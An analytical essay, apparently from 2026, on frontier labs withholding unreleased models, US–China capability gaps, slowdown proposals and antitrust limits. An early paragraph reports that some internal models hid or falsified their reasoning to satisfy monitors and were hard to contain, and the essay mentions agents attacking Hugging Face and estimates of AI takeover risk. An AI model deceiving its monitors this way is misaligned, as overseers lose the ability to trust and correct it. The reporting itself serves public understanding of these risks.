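Labs often have models stronger than anything they sell. In August, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it had no plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. A model that a lab never intends to sell may be a research prototype, so Model 2 is weak evidence that Anthropic was holding back its best work.

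By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people and systems monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

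The people Mills spoke to disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

The account relies on anonymous sources, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Many" could also mean a small share of two large workforces. But neither company's reply disputed the main point. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models.

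There is also public evidence of the gap between internal and released models. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a Claude research model that the company hadn't released. In June, Fable 5 gave the public roughly the abilities of Mythos Preview, about 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45.7 percent for Opus 4.8, which gives a rough idea of what the public had been missing.

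Part of the gap between what researchers and customers see comes from how much compute each uses, and releasing the models wouldn't close that part. Michael Parekh's newsletter essay *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* compares an Anthropic research run that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours with a $200-a-month subscription. A subscriber who used the whole monthly allowance at a steady rate would get about 3 million tokens in that time. Parekh relied on an outside estimate of the allowance, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the research model cost to run. Still, researchers who give a model ten times as much work are likely to see abilities, and perhaps dangers, that most customers never would.

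Both companies were selling new models when Mills's article appeared, so employees' doubts had not stopped releases altogether. If the companies adopted the proposal to keep models internal, they could still earn money by selling products and scientific work those models helped create. The public would learn much less about how fast AI was advancing, because release dates and public benchmarks would no longer reflect the best models.

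### What holding back a model does to research

Withholding a model speeds up a lab's research less than it might seem. Anthropic's staff would have had the productivity gains they reported from Mythos even if the company had also sold it to the public. Withholding it freed only some of the chips that would have run it for customers, because those customers still used older Claude models.

Suppose serving a new model would take 50 of a lab's 100 chips, while serving the same customers with an older one would take 40. Holding back the new model would leave researchers 60 chips instead of 50. Under Gan's square-root rule, research would go about 10 percent faster.

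Holding back a finished model loses the lab revenue. If Mythos would have earned Anthropic the $16 million a day in gross profit that OpenAI made while GPT-5 was its main model, waiting the nine weeks before Fable 5's launch cost Anthropic about $1 billion, enough to rent data centres from xAI for 25 days at the top rate in the two companies' later agreement. The real loss was probably smaller, since most customers kept paying for other models and Anthropic may not have had the chips to serve many more.

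A lab that withholds a model also learns less from users. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's classifiers more precise after launch. It also required customers to let it keep 30 days of their traffic so it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Vetted partners can provide some of this information, but they are a small group with unusual needs. Without ordinary users, a lab may take longer to build the safeguards that would let it release the next model.

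Withholding a model can also slow competitors. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers, a method called distillation. Rivals can't distil a model without access to it, so a lab could gain ground on them by keeping a model private even if its own research went no faster.

Anthropic also delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls, Amodei wrote in his November essay. Better monitoring and controls protect a company from what the model itself might do. Misuse classifiers are mainly meant to stop people outside the company, so poor classifiers wouldn't explain a delay in internal use.

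In February, Anthropic had given Mythos a 24-hour alignment review before making it widely available to staff. It was the first time the company had done this, and a one-day delay can hardly have slowed its research. Limits on a stronger model could delay research more. If a model would make research 25 percent faster and staff couldn't use it for four weeks, the lab would lose nearly six days. Anthropic's staff kept some access, which would reduce the loss, and Amodei didn't say how long the limits lasted.

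Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. The June shutdown of Fable 5 was forced. The limits on internal use are better evidence for Amodei's claim, because they slowed work that customers and regulators rarely see. Anthropic's embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture should be able to check how long those limits lasted and which projects they affected.

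## Whether one lab can slow down while its rivals do not

The labs acted alone when they paused training or held back models in 2026, and most of these steps lasted only weeks. If rivals quickly take the place of a lab that slows down, that lab probably can't hold back for much longer than that without falling behind. It could hold back longer if it had a long lead or if its rivals slowed down too.

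### How long the leads are

By Amodei's estimate, the gap between the leading American labs is usually a few months or less, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points, three more than Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5, which came out 12 weeks before Astra, scored 163, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Top scores were therefore rising by about half a point a week, which puts Google roughly six weeks behind.

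This was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. A lab with Google's money and chips can evidently fall behind for months and then recover.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July, scored 158, five points below Fable 5, or about ten weeks behind at the same rate. SCSP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American lead grew from about three points in January 2025 to nine that November. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6 percent below American ones in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent below over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

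The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes American and British government tests that partly measured K3's ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model in October, from China's Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the same gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

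Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead. When K3 came out, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos, a model about as strong as Fable 5, for nearly five months. By that measure, Anthropic was nearly five months ahead, or somewhat more because K3 was weaker. That is close to the lower end of Amodei's range. But Chinese labs may also have had unreleased models.

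### What rivals did during OpenAI's pauses

The table sets OpenAI's pauses and releases beside what other labs did in the same months.

| Month | OpenAI | Other labs |
|---|---|---|
| July | Shut down its training container service on July 20, then stopped RL for two weeks on models meant for release | Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own |
| August | Restricted Astra from August 7, and still had its largest RL run on hold on August 18 | Anthropic kept higher-risk RL environments out of use for several weeks |
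| September | Released Astra on September 3, delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 and paused training again | Anthropic had Fable 5.1 on sale by September 1. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, then gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 |
| October | Had a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in use by October 23 | Google released Argon to the public on October 13. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November | Had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by November 25 | Anthropic had Fable 5.2 on sale by November 25, and announced its pretraining delay on November 30. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights |

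Google seems to have carried on as planned. It gave partners Argon two days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, but it must have trained the model well before then. It also waited 13 days before releasing Argon to everyone, and a lab rushing to exploit a rival's delay would probably not have waited.

Anthropic slowed part of its training at about the same time as OpenAI, but it had its own incidents to deal with, so the timing isn't clear evidence that one lab's restraint leads to another's. The Hugging Face attack itself may have had a wider effect. In September, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

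ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeals for a slowdown with METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. That acceleration began in late 2025, before OpenAI's pauses, so it can't have been a response to them. Anthropic did compete for OpenAI's customers in September, when it advertised fewer interruptions from its filters just as OpenAI was warning of more.

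Moonshot's progress is the best evidence that rivals will release capabilities that one lab holds back. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks built to test hacking skills. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers since June. By November, anyone could download Moonshot's model. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders about five months to prepare, which is useful, but it couldn't keep similar hacking skills from the public for much longer.

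OpenAI still shared first place in October after at least two pauses in training, which is good evidence that a leading lab can interrupt some of its training for a few weeks and keep its position. This doesn't show what would happen after a longer or more complete stop. At half a point a week, a lab that halted all progress for 90 days would lose more than six points. In October, that would have put OpenAI's best model three points behind Google's.

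Five months is also too short for outsiders to tell whether rivals sped up in response. Most of the models rivals released in the autumn were probably already in development in July, and outsiders don't know when the labs originally planned to release them. If a rival reacted in August by starting a larger training run, the resulting model might not appear until 2027. Anthropic was also holding back some of its training in August, so the summer was a poor test of what happens when one lab slows down alone.

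### Whether a slower America would slow China

In September, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He put that lead at six to 12 months, but hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two for safety work. American labs could gain that much time only if China slowed down as well.

That could happen without an agreement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American labs slowed. They divide Chinese progress into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets and the distillation of American models.

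A simple calculation shows why this division matters. Suppose Chinese labs are L months behind and advance as fast as American labs did before slowing down. Let d be the share of their progress that depends on the American pace and falls in proportion to it. If American labs drop to a fraction r of their old speed, Chinese labs drop to (1 − d) + dr. The gap then closes at a rate of (1 − d)(1 − r), so Chinese labs catch up after L / ((1 − d)(1 − r)) months. During that time, American labs have delayed their own progress by

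L / (1 − d) months.

A mild slowdown and a severe one give the same total delay before China catches up, because the fraction r cancels out. The mild one spreads that delay over a longer period.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the American pace | Delay with a 6-month lead | Delay with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
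| 75% | 24 months | 48 months |

On these assumptions, the lead of six to 12 months that Amodei describes would last a year or two if half of Chinese labs' progress depended on the American pace. Nobody knows the true share, but it would be lower at first because Chinese labs could keep learning from American models that were already public.

Anthropic has published evidence that the share is substantial. SCSP's report cites the company's claims that four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of these, collected over about six weeks, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that it especially valued new models.

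These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and SCSP warns that a narrowing gap doesn't prove that distillation caused it. The amount of alleged copying also doesn't closely match the strength of the models. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, about an eighth of Alibaba's total, yet Moonshot built K3. Z.ai, which had the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October, isn't among the four firms. It may have copied without Anthropic noticing, or it may have good engineers.

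Access to American chips is another possible source of dependence. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic blames the closeness of the race on distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres. An analysis that Anthropic cites estimates that Huawei will have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But if American labs slowed down, that alone wouldn't reduce Chinese labs' access to chips. Amodei wants tighter controls to reduce that access, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

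Security analysts were already debating how to stop Chinese labs from benefiting in these ways. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that K3's release had compressed a year of policy debate into one news cycle. Some American companies also depend on China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent developers now build products on Chinese open models. Using these models helps them make cheaper products, but it isn't evidence that the American frontier labs need Chinese models to advance.

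AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American development would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. But the group expects a slowdown by the United States alone to achieve only part of what it wants. In its illustrative example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed, and around 40 percent under regulation that keeps America ahead of China. Lifland would therefore pause American research as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have American labs resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

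### What the labs asked for

The employees who signed the July petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or specify a speed or date.

In September, the leaders of four of the five frontier labs, all but Meta, publicly backed a slower pace. Elon Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down. Demis Hassabis said the details still needed work, and Berkowitz pointed out that the labs had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

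OpenAI and Amodei each published a more detailed proposal on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It suggests measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help decide when a check is due.

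*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what a lab must show to pass it. A lab can therefore support the plan without knowing whether it would ever have to stop. An earlier OpenAI statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, had already urged frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles, so the company's interest in joint rules isn't just a reaction to the summer's incidents.

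Amodei proposes a legal waiting period that would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and that a government agency could extend substantially. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that even this would delay the most advanced systems by only a few months. The group has suggested a stricter rule that would make labs wait nine months after training a model before using it in AI research. Another option it offers is to require labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Labs could still earn plenty of revenue under that rule, which would make it easier for them to accept.

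### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A company can usually decide on its own to slow down, even after seeing its rivals do so, and companies can jointly ask the government for a law. A private agreement among labs to train models more slowly would be much riskier.

On September 18, six days after the four leaders endorsed pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Praising the same essay in public is weak evidence of a deal, especially when no one has specified how fast the labs should go. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to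 object if the labs try to work out the details of a slowdown among themselves.

The companies disagree about how much antitrust law matters. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and had written in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. They may have had different work in mind, because sharing research on monitoring carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a maximum speed.

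A legally required waiting period would largely avoid the problem, since each lab would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a deal with its competitors. OpenAI's shared thresholds could be more of a problem if the labs adopted them without a law.

### Unable to slow down alone, or unwilling?

OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. By this account, the labs want rules because competition prevents them from being as careful as they would like. A less charitable reading is that they could do more on their own, and that asking for rules lets them put off the sacrifice until every lab has to make it.

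Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough measure of the difference between what a lab will do alone and what it wants from everyone. The company's own wait is 14 days, but it wants the law to require 60 to 90. Competition is the obvious explanation, though a company testing a new procedure might start with a short wait even if it had no rivals. Anthropic calls its rule an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

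Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer to slow down far too small. He compares the labs to a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop.

Events in 2026 suggest that competition does not rule out all restraint. OpenAI still shared first place, and Google returned to within a few points of the leaders after months further back. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision suggests that he expected shareholders to make caution harder, and that a lab can sometimes choose to avoid such pressure.

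Anthropic has also influenced others by acting first. In September it committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei notes that a later White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. But evaluators slow a lab far less than a long pause would, so rivals have less to lose by copying the practice.

Competition is a more convincing excuse for avoiding restraints that last for months. The leading American labs were about six weeks apart in October, so a lab that gave up several months of progress would probably lose its place unless others slowed down too. The labs have little need to wait for a law before taking steps that delay them by a few weeks or less. Anthropic could voluntarily extend its waiting period to 60 days to learn more about how long a lab can wait without losing its place. Its researchers could keep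 working with older models during each wait.
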